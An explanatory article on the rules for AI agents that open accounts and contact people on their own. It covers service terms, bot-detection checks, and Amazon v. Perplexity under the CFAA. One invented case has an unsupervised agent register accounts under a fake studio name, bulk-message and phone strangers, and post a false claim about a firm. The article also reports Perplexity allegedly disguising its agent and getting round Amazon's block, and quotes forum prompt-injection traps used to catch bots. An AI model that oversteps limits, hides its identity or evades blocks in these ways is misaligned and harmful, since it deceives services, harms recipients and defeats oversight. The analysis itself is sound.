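# Rules for AI agents that open accounts and contact people on their own

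## What an AI agent does when it signs up for services and writes to people

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions online, such as filling in forms or sending messages, with little or no approval of each step. People use agents to book travel, compare prices, handle office paperwork and look for customers. Some of these tasks require an account on a website, and some involve messaging a stranger. So agents now open accounts and contact people who never asked to hear from them, and they do it in bulk. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) describes agents doing this on a platform called iLands.

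Different laws and rules cover different steps of what an agent does: computer-crime statutes, contract law, each website's terms, rules on spam and telemarketing, and newer laws on AI disclosure. Legislators and companies wrote most of them with a human user in mind. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), an economic study of agents inside user accounts, points out that websites long operated on the premise that whoever holds an account also operates it.

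*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways agents differ from earlier software. An agent acts on outside systems, such as a flight-booking site, whereas a chatbot deals only with its user. An agent can also work from a loose instruction, such as "find me clients", and fill in the steps, while an ordinary program needs exact instructions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, applied similar criteria. To qualify, a system had to pursue a broad goal through steps of its own, choose its tools, make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, and change something outside the conversation. Products differ in how much human approval they require. Some browser agents stop for the user before a login or a payment. With two others, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, a user cannot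 easily step in until the task is finished.

### Filling in the form, catching the email, sending the message

Many services publish an API, an interface through which one program sends commands to another, and an agent can call it directly. Otherwise the agent can use the ordinary web page by clicking, typing and moving from page to page. Perplexity's agent, for example, takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site, according to an August 2026 ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

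Whether an agent uses an API or the ordinary web page affects who is in control. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, are somewhat reassured that software can't buy anything from a shop that doesn't cooperate. This is convincing for an API, which the shop can close, but less so for an agent on the ordinary web page. Six of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined send a browser label like Chrome's and connect from home or local internet addresses. Their traffic therefore resembles a person's, and a shop may be cooperating with an agent without knowing it.

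An AI agent signs up for a service the way a person would. It enters a name, an email address and a password, and ticks the box that accepts the terms. The service then emails a one-time code or a link to check that whoever registered can read mail at that address. The agent opens the message and enters the code or follows the link, and the account becomes active.

Agents used to get stuck at the confirmation email, because it went to a human's inbox. Several companies now sell products that avoid this problem. In April 2026 Nylas (2026) launched mailboxes for agents "that need their own identity instead of access to a human's inbox". According to Nylas's instructions for developers, the agent registers with its new address, its software receives a notice when the confirmation arrives, and the agent completes the registration alone. AgentMail sells a similar product that also lets the agent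 open the mailbox. The agent supplies its operator's email address and a username, and receives an inbox and a key for using it. Until the operator claims the inbox, the agent can write only to the operator.

Once an agent has a mailbox, it can send a message with one more command, which contains an address, a subject line and text the model has generated. A phone call also requires a calling service and a synthetic voice. In both cases, contacting the four-hundredth person takes little more human effort than contacting the first.

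### The four parties

The *operator* is the person or organisation that starts an agent and for whom it acts. Computer scientists usually call this party the "user", and lawyers call it the "principal". The EU AI Act uses "operator" more broadly and calls a professional user a "deployer". Operators want to hand over a task without supervising every step, and they would like some protection if the agent does something they didn't ask for.

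The *provider* is the company that builds the agent or offers it to operators. Providers want their agents to work on as many sites as possible, and to know in advance which sites those will be. Adapting an agent to a particular site costs money, most of which is wasted if the site later blocks the agent. Economists call this a hold-up problem, and it is central to Zhang and Xu's model.

The *service* is the website, app or platform on which the agent opens or uses an account. It has good reasons to be wary of agents, because automated use can add load, weaken the signals that reveal fraud, bypass advertising and expose other people's data. A less good reason is that blocking agents can also keep out competitors. Services therefore want the final say over which software can use them. In Zhang and Xu's model, giving services that control leads operators and providers to invest too little in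 useful automation, while giving it to operators leaves the provider with too little reason to prevent harm to others.

The *recipient* is the person whom the agent contacts. Recipients are not a party to that model, which treats harm to outsiders as a loss that the provider does not fully bear. In practice, too, recipients often have no contract with the operator or the provider, and so no terms to point to when something goes wrong. They want to be left alone or, failing that, to know whom they are dealing with. Kgomo, in *When the Senders Are Machines*, describes a business pitch received in September 2026 from an agent that openly identified itself as an AI. Kgomo still could not tell whether a person had used software to make the approach or the software had picked the target, or who would take responsibility for the exchange if Kgomo replied. Other recipients may not even learn that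 the sender is an AI. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing this by default for 21 of the 30 agents they studied.

### Whose account the agent uses

Much of the law turns on whose account the agent is using.

With a *borrowed account*, the agent works inside an account that belongs to the operator, as when a traveller logs in to an airline's site and lets an agent search for flights there. The service already knows this customer and has a contract with them. Zhang and Xu stress that the agent gains no separate claim against the service and no permissions beyond the account holder's. It is still disputed whether a right to do something by hand includes a right to have software do it. *Amazon v. Perplexity* arose from this kind of situation. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that an agent shopped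 inside customers' password-protected accounts at their direction, allegedly without identifying itself to Amazon.

An agent may also open a *new account in the operator's name*. The service may never have dealt with the operator before, so it has to rely on someone else to confirm who the operator is. Cloudflare (2026), a company that hosts and protects websites, describes one way to do this. The operator first signs in to Stripe, a payments company, which vouches for the operator's identity. Cloudflare then creates an account if none exists for that email address and returns the credentials the agent needs. The agent can then buy a web domain and publish a site. The human must still accept Cloudflare's terms, the agent never sees the card number, and Stripe caps spending by default at $100 a month per supplier.

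The *agent's own account* is an account opened by or for the agent under a name that is not the operator's. AgentMail recommends this arrangement because a login borrowed from a human stops working as soon as two agents need it. For everyone else it is the hardest case, because the name on the account may not lead to anyone. The account is the agent's only in a loose sense, since the law does not recognise software as a person that could hold it. Some person or company has to be the holder instead, and the registration form may not show who that is.

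### Identity, authority and attribution

Anyone who deals with an agent may need to know who it is, whether it is allowed to take a given action for the person it represents, and who is responsible for that action afterwards. The same few documents often answer all three questions for a human customer, but for an agent, answering one does not settle the others.

*Identity* concerns who or what is at the other end. For software, there are several correct answers. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes four: the trained model, a particular configuration of it, the copy running at this moment, and the permission that copy carries from a person or organisation. One configuration can run as thousands of copies at once, so a product's name does not show which copy sent an email or on whose behalf. An agent has no legal personality, so its standing in law can come only from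 a person or organisation behind it.

*Authority* is permission to act. When an operator permits an agent to do specified things, that is a *delegation*, and it has limits. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes binding an identity to an agent, which establishes whom it acts for, from delegation, which sets how far it may go. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a scheme in which an agent has an owner who is responsible for it, but its permission to act is temporary, ending on a set date or earlier if the owner revokes it.

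Many agents skip this explicit delegation and log in as the operator, which hides the agent from the service. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and favours a credential that names both the operator and the agent. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) write that outsiders should be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human, and that it has the permissions the action requires.

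In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another, the principal, under the principal's control. Desai and Riedl give the example of an assistant whose boss says at 3 p.m. that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone. The assistant pays $150 for a courier when the post would have cost $75. That was probably within the assistant's authority, because the test is what an agent in that position could reasonably believe the principal wanted. An operator who types "find me clients" leaves just as much unsaid. But software cannot consent to a relationship and does not fear liability, so Desai and Riedl reject applying agency law directly to AI agents and instead use it as a guide to the problems designers should solve.

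*Attribution* means finding out, after an agent has acted, which person or organisation is responsible for it. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing agents, states, "An agent acting on behalf of a user is not the user." A usable record must therefore show who requested an action, which software carried it out and under whose authority. Chan and colleagues compare the link between an agent and a legal person to a car's number plate. Passers-by cannot tell from the plate who owns the car, but the authorities can look it up, and the plate is useful even when the owner turns out not to be the only one at fault.

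Attribution is more pressing with AI agents than with human intermediaries. When a human agent makes a contract without revealing that there is a principal, the other side can hold the agent personally to the contract. An AI agent has no legal personality, so it cannot be held to the contract, and a recipient who cannot find the operator may have nobody to pursue except the provider or the service. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, outlines a project on agents inside businesses and leaves "external agents from untrusted sources" for possible later work. To a service or a recipient, an unknown agent that signs up or writes unasked falls into that second category.

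### An invented case: the designer's agent

A freelance designer in California tells an agent to find clients and approves none of the steps it takes. The agent opens an email address, a code-hosting account to display sample work, and a social media account. It registers all three as its own accounts under an invented studio name and accepts three sets of terms that the designer never reads. It emails 400 businesses, 40 in Germany and the rest in the United States, and telephones 10 people with a synthetic voice. Then it posts a false claim on the social media account that a particular firm does not pay its freelancers.

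Taken in the order in which they arise, the questions are these:

1. Do the three services let an agent hold an account, and how could they have kept this one out?
2. If a service forbids agents, does the agent's entry break the law on unauthorised access to computers?
3. Do the three sets of terms bind the designer?
4. How could a service have checked that the agent was acting with the designer's authority?
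5. Were the 400 emails and the 10 calls lawful, and does the answer change for the 40 businesses in Germany?
6. Did the agent have to tell these people that it was an AI, and that it was acting for the designer?
7. How could the firm named in the post get from an invented studio name to the designer?
8. Who pays for the harm to the firm: the designer, the provider, the social media service, or nobody?

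## Which services let an agent hold an account, and how they stop the others

At least two of the designer's three accounts could have been legitimate. GitHub and X let software run an account if a person takes responsibility for it. Shopping sites are stricter, and a few newer services exist mainly for agents. The designer's agent got into trouble because it filled in the forms itself, under a name that couldn't be traced to anyone.

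### What the terms allow

GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, mainly restricts how accounts are created. Its *Terms of Service*, in the version effective from 27 April 2026, include the rule "You must be a human to create an Account" and forbid accounts that bots register. They allow a "machine account", used only for automated tasks, if an individual human sets it up, accepts the terms on its behalf, gives a valid email address and is responsible for what it does. Several people may direct a machine account, and each person may have one free machine account as well as a free personal one.

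GitHub's rules therefore let an agent use a machine account but not register one. A human must have accepted responsibility for the account, but GitHub asks for very little information about that person and may not know who they are. A real name is optional on a free account unless the user is signing up for a company.

In its guidance for developers, the social network X requires an automated account to carry a label on its profile, state in its bio that it is a bot and who operates it, and link to an account that a human manages. X's *About automated account labels* says the label shows readers that the account "is not human-run". The bot must also use X's API. Under X's *Automation rules* (2026), updated in April, an operator whose software clicks through the ordinary website risks permanent suspension.

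For an agent looking for clients, X's limits on contact matter more than the label. An automated account may send direct messages only to people who have asked for or clearly invited them, and following the account doesn't count as an invitation. It may reply only to people who engaged with it first, and only once per interaction. A bot that uses AI to write its replies needs X's "prior written and explicit approval". The designer's agent could therefore have posted samples of finished work on X all year, but could not have approached strangers from the account.

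Amazon lets agents use its site only while they identify themselves. Its *Conditions of Use* (30 May 2025) define an agent as any software or service that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" on someone's behalf. An agent must include its name in every web request, answer truthfully if asked whether it is a human or a computer, and leave if Amazon tells it to. It may not imitate the speed or pattern of human typing or complete a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. The version dated 14 August 2026 still requires agents to identify themselves, according to ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms.

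Amazon's section on agents does not mention opening an account, but if a CAPTCHA appears during registration, an agent that follows the CAPTCHA rule has to stop and bring in its operator.

Amazon's sellers have a separate agreement. According to Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026*, their agents must also identify themselves and stop access on request. Sellers who replied to the notice asked how broadly this applied. One used software to collect orders and send back tracking numbers, and another used an outside service to claim reimbursements. The scope was unclear because "semi-autonomous action" could describe a lot of routine office software.

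eBay has gone further. Since 20 February 2026 its user agreement has prohibited "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots" and any process that tries to place orders without human review, unless eBay gives permission, according to PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents*. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI model on which these agents run.) The mention of human review might suggest that an agent is acceptable if it pauses for approval before it pays. The clause doesn't support that reading. Its named tools are only examples within a ban on all "automated means", so a bot that runs on a language model breaks the rule even if a person confirms each purchase.

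Depop, a second-hand marketplace that eBay bought in 2026, will adopt nearly the same wording for its US users on 1 January 2027 (Morton, 2026, *Depop Adds AI Agent Restrictions, Arbitration & Class Action Waiver*). Depop's terms for the rest of the world keep an older ban on bots and outside software and don't mention AI agents. The practical difference may be small, since an AI shopping agent is a bot under either version. Both companies restrict automated buying but still allow tools that bring in stock by listing one item on several marketplaces at once.

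Some services invite agents to join. Moltbook is a social network on which agents post and people mostly watch. In early 2026, a person needed an X account to verify that they owned an agent before it could join, according to Tom's Guide's *1.6 million AI bots are on Moltbook*. Moltbook revised its terms that March, a few days after Meta bought it. Digital Today reports that the terms require users to be at least 13 and take full responsibility for their agents, and give the agents no legal rights. Under its *Terms of Use*, dated 1 February 2026, the online game SpaceMolt "welcomes AI agents as players", holds them to the same standards as humans, and makes operators responsible for how their agents behave.

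| Service | Date of terms | Position on agents | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 27 April 2026 | Software may run an account that a human opens | The human accepts the terms, gives a valid email address and answers for the account |
| X | April 2026 | Labelled bots allowed | Operator named in the bio, linked human-managed account, API only, approval for AI replies |
| Amazon, shoppers | 30 May 2025; duty to identify still present on 14 August 2026 | Allowed if identified | No completing CAPTCHAs, no imitating humans, leave on request |
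| Amazon, sellers | 4 March 2026 | Allowed if identified | Follow Amazon's agent policy, leave on request |
| eBay | 20 February 2026 | No automated access without permission | Listing tools excepted |
| Depop, US | 1 January 2027 | No automated access without permission | Listing tools excepted |
| Moltbook | March 2026 | Made for agents | Owner aged 13 or over, who answers for the agent |
| SpaceMolt | 1 February 2026 | Agents welcome as players | Operator answers for the agent |

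The company whose model runs the agent can add its own limits, which apply on every site the agent uses. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a revised usage policy that took effect on 12 November 2026. It bans using Claude to build networks of fake websites meant to influence search engines and AI answers, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. The designer's invented studio is a much smaller deception, and it is not clear that a rule about networks of fake sites would cover it. A provider's policy is also of limited use to the service. GitHub is not a party to the contract between the designer and the provider, so it would have to complain to the provider and hope it acted.

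### Checks at the door

Written terms stop only those who obey them, so services rely on a series of checks to stop everyone else. They adopted most of these checks to block simpler bots.

The most familiar check is the CAPTCHA. A service can also check a visitor's network address. Few people browse from a data centre, where companies rent out servers, so an address there counts against a new visitor. *Browser fingerprinting* compares the technical details a browser reveals with those of known automated tools. Some services text a code to a phone number, which makes each extra account more expensive because phone numbers cost more than email addresses. Others let almost anyone register but restrict new accounts for some days. Smaller communities often ask for a written application, which a moderator reads.

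Large services combine several of these signals. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) describes how Cloudflare, for example, uses known fingerprints, tests that run inside the browser and machine-learning models to score how likely each request is to be automated. Few of these signals establish who the visitor is, so a service can be quite sure that it is dealing with software without knowing whose software it is.

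Xu and Li also tested how well a website can distinguish people, AI agents and ordinary scripts by their behaviour. They used a mock shop and set three tasks, such as choosing a wireless mouse within a budget. Twelve people did each task twice, which gave 72 human visits. Three kinds of AI agent made 216 visits and six kinds of scripted bot made 432. Some of the bots posed as humans and others as agents. The researchers measured 40 features of each visit that the shop could observe, including pointer movement, scrolling and timing. They trained four statistical classifiers on two of the tasks and tested them on the third, using people whose visits were not in the training data.

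The classifiers averaged 95.8 per cent accuracy. The best labelled all 600 test visits correctly, and the worst made 47 mistakes. Every mistake confused a bot with an agent, and none involved a person.

This result is weak evidence that the problem is solved, because the test included only 24 human visits, made by four people. Even if those visits were independent, no errors in 24 would be compatible with a true error rate of nearly 12 per cent. A service with 10,000 human sign-ups a day could not accept a system on that evidence, because it might turn away more than 1,000 people daily. None of the AI agents tried to pass as human, so the study gives no error rate for the agents that a service would most like to catch. Telling agents from people is probably also harder at sign-up than on a shopping trip, because a registration form involves less scrolling and choosing.

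The fingerprint results are less encouraging for services. Bots and agents that used the same browser tools had identical network fingerprints, and several automated set-ups matched ordinary Chrome. The median pause between requests was 3.2 seconds for agents and 0.6 seconds for people, but Xu and Li consider timing unreliable because it is easy to alter. How visitors moved around the page helped the classifiers most.

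Xu and Li were mainly interested in a check that works the other way round, for services that want to admit agents and keep out simple scripts. The visitor reads a passage of roughly 800 words and answers a question about it. Eight language models answered 96.5 per cent of these questions correctly, while two scripts answered 21 and 4 per cent correctly. For each answer, a model used about 1,650 tokens, the small units of text for which AI companies charge. The check might help a service like Moltbook keep out scripts. It would do less against people posing as agents, who can also read, and an abuser could use a model once to get in and then switch to a script.

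### What two agents reported

Evidence from the agents' side is scarce. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026), published on 2 September, contains two letters from agents. Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, called the letters "vaguely coherent". Both give the agents' own versions of events, and Schneier does not mention checking them.

The first agent wrote that its operator had given it a server, $4.75 in cryptocurrency and 24 hours to turn the money into $10. It could not borrow the operator's identity, forge documents, defeat identity verification, or claim to be human to anyone who sincerely asked. By its account, identity verification "blocked me zero times in twenty hours" because other obstacles came first.

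CAPTCHAs stopped the agent at the newsletter service Substack, at four servers of the social network Mastodon and at most of the servers it tried on Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion forums. GitHub and the technology forum Hacker News objected to its data-centre address. One large Lemmy server deleted a post because the account was less than a week old. Payment companies and freelance marketplaces were no use because money takes days to settle. Reddit's registration page needed a full browser, which was too heavy for the agent's small machine.

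The last two obstacles stopped this agent because it had little money and time. They aren't defences against bots, and they would hardly hinder a business with an ordinary computer and a month to spare. The finding about identity checks also depends on the agent's circumstances, since an agent that never gets as far as a payout will not be asked for a passport. It is unclear from the letter whether the agent failed the CAPTCHAs or declined to attempt them.

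The second agent had surveyed the application forms on Lemmy. It contacted 497 servers, of which 477 responded and 257 required a written application. Eight of the 257 forms, or 3.1 per cent, contained a trap for language models. The form on the largest of these eight servers ends with an instruction for bots to ignore everything above and give the answer to a small sum. People skip this instruction, but a careless model follows it and submits "48" as its application. Another form hides its instruction in characters that people cannot see. Security researchers call this technique *prompt injection*, which means planting text that a model will take for an order. Attackers normally use it, but these moderators use it to catch bots.

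According to the agent, servers with a trap have 67,110 of the network's 530,509 users, or about one in eight. But 58,455 of those users are on a single server, so the defence is not common. Only three of the eight traps ask for something a script could check automatically, and the agent conceded that they catch only naive models. It said it had not applied to any of the servers because the questions were meant to catch invented answers.

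### Whether bans reward concealment

The first agent also argued in its letter that agents have a reason to hide that they are AIs if disclosing it gains them nothing. "There is no channel for a bot that wants to be labelled," it wrote. It had declared itself an AI in the first line of every post, yet services refused it just as they would refuse a bot that didn't disclose this.

The agent's experience is weak evidence. Its rules required honesty, so it never tried the same services while concealing what it was and had nothing to compare. It disclosed what it was in its posts, so a CAPTCHA on a registration page could not have been a response to that disclosure. The general claim is also wrong. X has a channel for labelled bots, GitHub has machine accounts, and Amazon prescribes a way for agents to identify themselves. The agent could not use the first two because they require a responsible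 human and it was forbidden to use its operator's identity. It had no channel for a bot that admits to being a bot but won't say whose it is, and services have good reason not to provide one.

A service that bans agents can still give operators a reason to conceal them. Let *v* be what access is worth to the operator, *p* the chance that the service catches a concealed agent, *L* the operator's loss if that happens, and *q* the chance that the service admits an agent that declares itself. Declaring is worth *qv*, and concealing is worth (1 − *p*)*v* − *pL*. Under a complete ban *q* is zero, so concealing is worth more than declaring whenever *p* is less than *v*/(*v* + *L*).

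Suppose a social media account would bring the designer $200 of work. If the account is new and took $20 worth of effort to set up, concealing the agent is worthwhile unless the chance of being caught is above 91 per cent. If the agent works inside the designer's own long-established account, which would cost $2,000 to lose, concealment is worthwhile only when that chance is below 9 per cent. So the threat of a ban deters concealment fairly well when an agent uses someone's established account, but does little when it opens a new one under an invented name.

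Amazon requires agents to identify themselves, which also makes them easier to exclude. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, Amazon sued Perplexity for allegedly disguising its agent as a human user, and Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising. Whatever Amazon's motive, a provider that expects to be excluded has little reason to identify its agent.

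Services have their own reasons to restrict agents, starting with volume. The time it takes a person to fill in a form used to limit how many forms arrived, and software removes that limit. If a moderator needs two minutes to read an application, 400 applications from agents take more than 13 hours, and the agents' operators do none of that work. On Moltbook, for example, researchers who found the database exposed in February 2026 counted 1.5 million agents belonging to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each.

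Fraud is the other worry, and Moltbook is a useful test because it let agents in. Within hours, people were using it to promote cryptocurrencies, and swarms of bots were manipulating the votes on posts, according to the University of Melbourne's *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI*. Much of this came from the humans who instructed the bots, but a service has to clean it up either way.

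These reasons explain a barrier at sign-up better than they explain a ban on shopping agents. An agent that buys one pair of boots through a customer's existing account adds little load and acts for a paying customer. *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist* (Mingas, 2026) reports that eBay's stated aim is to protect human buyers' experience and its own revenue from uncontrolled bots. A shop that earns money from advertisements and suggested purchases loses some of that income when software browses for the customer, even if the software behaves perfectly.

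A declaration alone is not enough reason to admit a bot, because anyone, including a spammer, can type "I am an AI". It becomes useful when it connects the bot to someone who has something to lose if the bot misbehaves. GitHub and X try to do this by requiring a responsible human, and signed requests or credentials that prove a real person is involved might do it with less paperwork. In the algebra, such schemes raise *q* for operators who come forward, but they do nothing for an operator whose purpose the service forbids. X, for example, forbids unsolicited bulk messages with or without a label, so someone who wants to send them gains nothing by declaring the bot. The first agent's argument supports giving harmless agents an approved way to open accounts, but it is a poor reason to remove the checks.

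### The designer's three accounts

The email address is the easiest of the three. The agent would have broken no rule against automated sign-up by using a mailbox from Nylas or AgentMail. AgentMail would also have required the designer to claim the inbox first, so at least one human step would have come before the 400 emails.

If the code-hosting account is on GitHub, the agent broke the terms by registering it itself. The invented studio name didn't break them, because GitHub doesn't require a real name for a free account. The designer could have opened a machine account in a few minutes, accepted the terms and given the agent the login.

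The account has more problems on X. It has no label, no named operator and no link to an account that the designer manages. If the agent worked through the website, X could permanently suspend the account for that alone. The designer could have fixed all of this and kept the studio's name on the profile, as long as the bio also said who ran the bot. Under X's terms in force since October 2026, users are responsible for features that act autonomously on their behalf (*Updates to our Terms of Service*, 2026).

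Whether the services could have kept the agent out depends partly on where it was running. If it ran on a rented server, a service might have refused it, as the first agent reported that GitHub did. If it ran in a browser on the designer's laptop, it would have had an ordinary home IP address and perhaps an ordinary browser fingerprint, so the services would have had to rely on a CAPTCHA or on how it moved around the page. A waiting period for new accounts would have worked in either case. Under a seven-day rule like the one on the large Lemmy server, the false claim about the firm could not have stayed up during the account's first week, whether a person or an agent had written it.

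A service that discovers the agent later can close the account. This is a small penalty for the designer, who loses only an invented studio name and a profile a few days old.

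## Whether entering a service against its wishes breaks the law

An operator loses very little when a service closes an account, so services that want a stronger deterrent have gone to court. In the United States they often start with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against unauthorised access to computers, because it carries criminal penalties as well as a right to sue. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that Perplexity probably did not break this law when its agent shopped on Amazon against Amazon's wishes. The ruling helps providers whose agents work inside a customer's own browser, but it is less useful to an operator like the designer, whose agent opened its own accounts.

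### What the CFAA forbids

The relevant part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization", or exceeds the access they have, and obtains information by doing so. It covers almost any web server because it protects every computer used in interstate or foreign commerce. A company can sue under this part if it lost at least $5,000 within a year.

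The CFAA does not define "authorization". A website could argue that its terms of service set the conditions for entry, so anyone who breaks them enters without it. On that reading, a person who lies about their age on a dating site commits a federal crime. Prosecutors made a similar argument against Lori Drew, a Missouri woman whom a jury convicted in 2008 over a fake MySpace profile that broke the site's terms. The trial judge threw out the verdict the next year, ruling that a law that made every such breach a crime would be too vague. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors that using a pseudonym on a social network that bans pseudonyms is not enough for a federal charge.

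Three later cases clarified the rule. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power ran a website that showed people's contacts from several social networks on one page. With its users' permission, it had promotional messages sent to their Facebook friends, and it continued after Facebook told it by letter to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Power violated the CFAA after receiving the letter, because it needed permission from Facebook as well as from its users. The court added that breaching a website's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA.

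In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was entitled to search, though his department's policy forbade searches of that kind. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because access depends on whether a person may enter a part of a system, whatever their purpose. It compared this to a gate that is either up or down. The Court did not decide whether a contract term can be a gate, or only a technical barrier such as a password.

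In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a data company copied profiles that LinkedIn's members had made public, and LinkedIn told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held that the CFAA's ban on access "without authorization" probably does not apply to pages that anyone can visit without a password.

These cases did not settle whether an agent breaks the law by entering a customer's account when the customer, like Power's users, has a password and wants the agent to enter, but the service has told the agent's provider to stay out.

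### How Amazon came to sue Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity began before Perplexity released its Comet browser in 2025. According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon alleged that in November 2024 a Perplexity tool called "Buy with Pro" was placing orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Comet's built-in agent, the Assistant, works in customers' own accounts instead.

Before the release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to enter Amazon's store. The dispute centred on the *user-agent string*, a short text that a browser sends with each request to identify itself. Amazon could have blocked the Assistant if Comet had identified it in this string, but Perplexity chose not to do so.

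Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got round it, according to the complaint as summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after the block. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of evading identification and so interfering with Amazon's efforts to manage security risks. Amazon sued a few days later under the CFAA and California's equivalent.

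On 9 March 2026 the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the court decides the case. She followed *Power Ventures* and wrote that Amazon had strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts with the customer's permission "but without authorization by Amazon". The order barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon's protected systems and from using, creating or taking over Amazon accounts to do so, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. It also required Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March.

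### Why the appeals court sided with Perplexity

A three-judge panel lifted the injunction on 4 August. Judge Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) depends on who was accessing Amazon's computers, a point that earlier cases had mostly taken for granted.

The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the panel read that word to mean a person, which in law includes a company. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", however advanced it is. So either the customer or Perplexity must have accessed the computer.

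The panel then took the meaning of "access" from *Van Buren*, where the Supreme Court described it as entering a computer system or a part of one. Only the browser on the customer's computer communicates with Amazon, while Perplexity's servers work from the Assistant's screenshots. The panel held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions do not by themselves amount to entering Amazon's computers, which the customer does with the Assistant's help.

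*Power Ventures* was the obvious obstacle, since Power also had its users' permission and ignored an objection. Smith answered that the judges in that case had assumed Power accessed Facebook and had discussed only whether the access was authorised. This reading is fair, but it leaves the two cases very similar. Cooley distinguishes them by the route the traffic took. Power's own systems sent messages on Facebook, while Comet's traffic went through the customer's machine.

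Perplexity's preferred precedent, *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), was not a perfect fit either. In that case, a trial court refused to apply the CFAA to a browser extension that recorded data Facebook had already sent to users, but Smith noted that the Assistant appears to do more than collect data passively.

The panel found support in the *rule of lenity*, under which courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applies even when one company sues another under the CFAA, because the same words define the crime. Even if Amazon's reading was reasonable, the panel reasoned, holding Perplexity liable would require a novel interpretation far from the statute's purpose of preventing hacking. That interpretation could also expose customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity get in.

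If the customer is the one who accesses Amazon, Amazon could try to sue the customer. Eric Goldman, a law professor, raises this problem in comments on a post by McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. An ordinary shopper probably has little to fear under the CFAA, because they have a valid account and using a forbidden tool is much like the sergeant's search for a forbidden purpose. A customer whom Amazon had personally banned, and who came back through an agent, would be in a weaker position.

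The panel rejected Amazon's claim under California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act for the same reason, but its reasoning is less convincing here. The California law also applies to a person who *causes* someone's computer "to be accessed", and it defines access to include causing input to a computer. Perplexity's servers determine where the Assistant clicks, so it is not obvious why a customer who types "buy dish soap" causes those clicks and Perplexity does not. Smith replied only that the law still focuses on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was the user.

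Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not pick the best price or delivery method, but the panel thought this harm was too abstract. Only one of the security risks in the declaration from Amazon's expert involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon.

Smith limited the decision to "access" under these statutes, on the evidence then before the court. The panel did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs), or whether a provider could control an agent so closely that the provider itself enters the website. It also did not address the $5,000 loss requirement. A footnote preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. Because the appeal concerned a temporary order, the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win, and the case continues.

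### The best case for each side

Amazon's strongest argument is that customers cannot give permission on Amazon's behalf. The judges in *Power Ventures* illustrated this with a safe deposit box. A friend may lend you the key to their box, but the bank can still throw you out if you arrive with a shotgun. Amazon runs the servers and must deal with the consequences if someone tricks an agent into misusing an account. In its October letter, Amazon also complained that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security.

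Amazon also argued that if Perplexity's servers make the Assistant's decisions, the law should treat the resulting actions as Perplexity's. A browser such as Safari displays a page and perhaps fills in an address, whereas the Assistant decides where to go next. Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving "like an efficient human shopper".

Perplexity replied that the Assistant has no intentions of its own and does what the customer asks, so it is closer to the Safari browser than Amazon claimed. It also said that login details stay on the customer's device, according to Insurance Journal (2025). "User agents are exactly that: agents of the user," the company wrote in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*.

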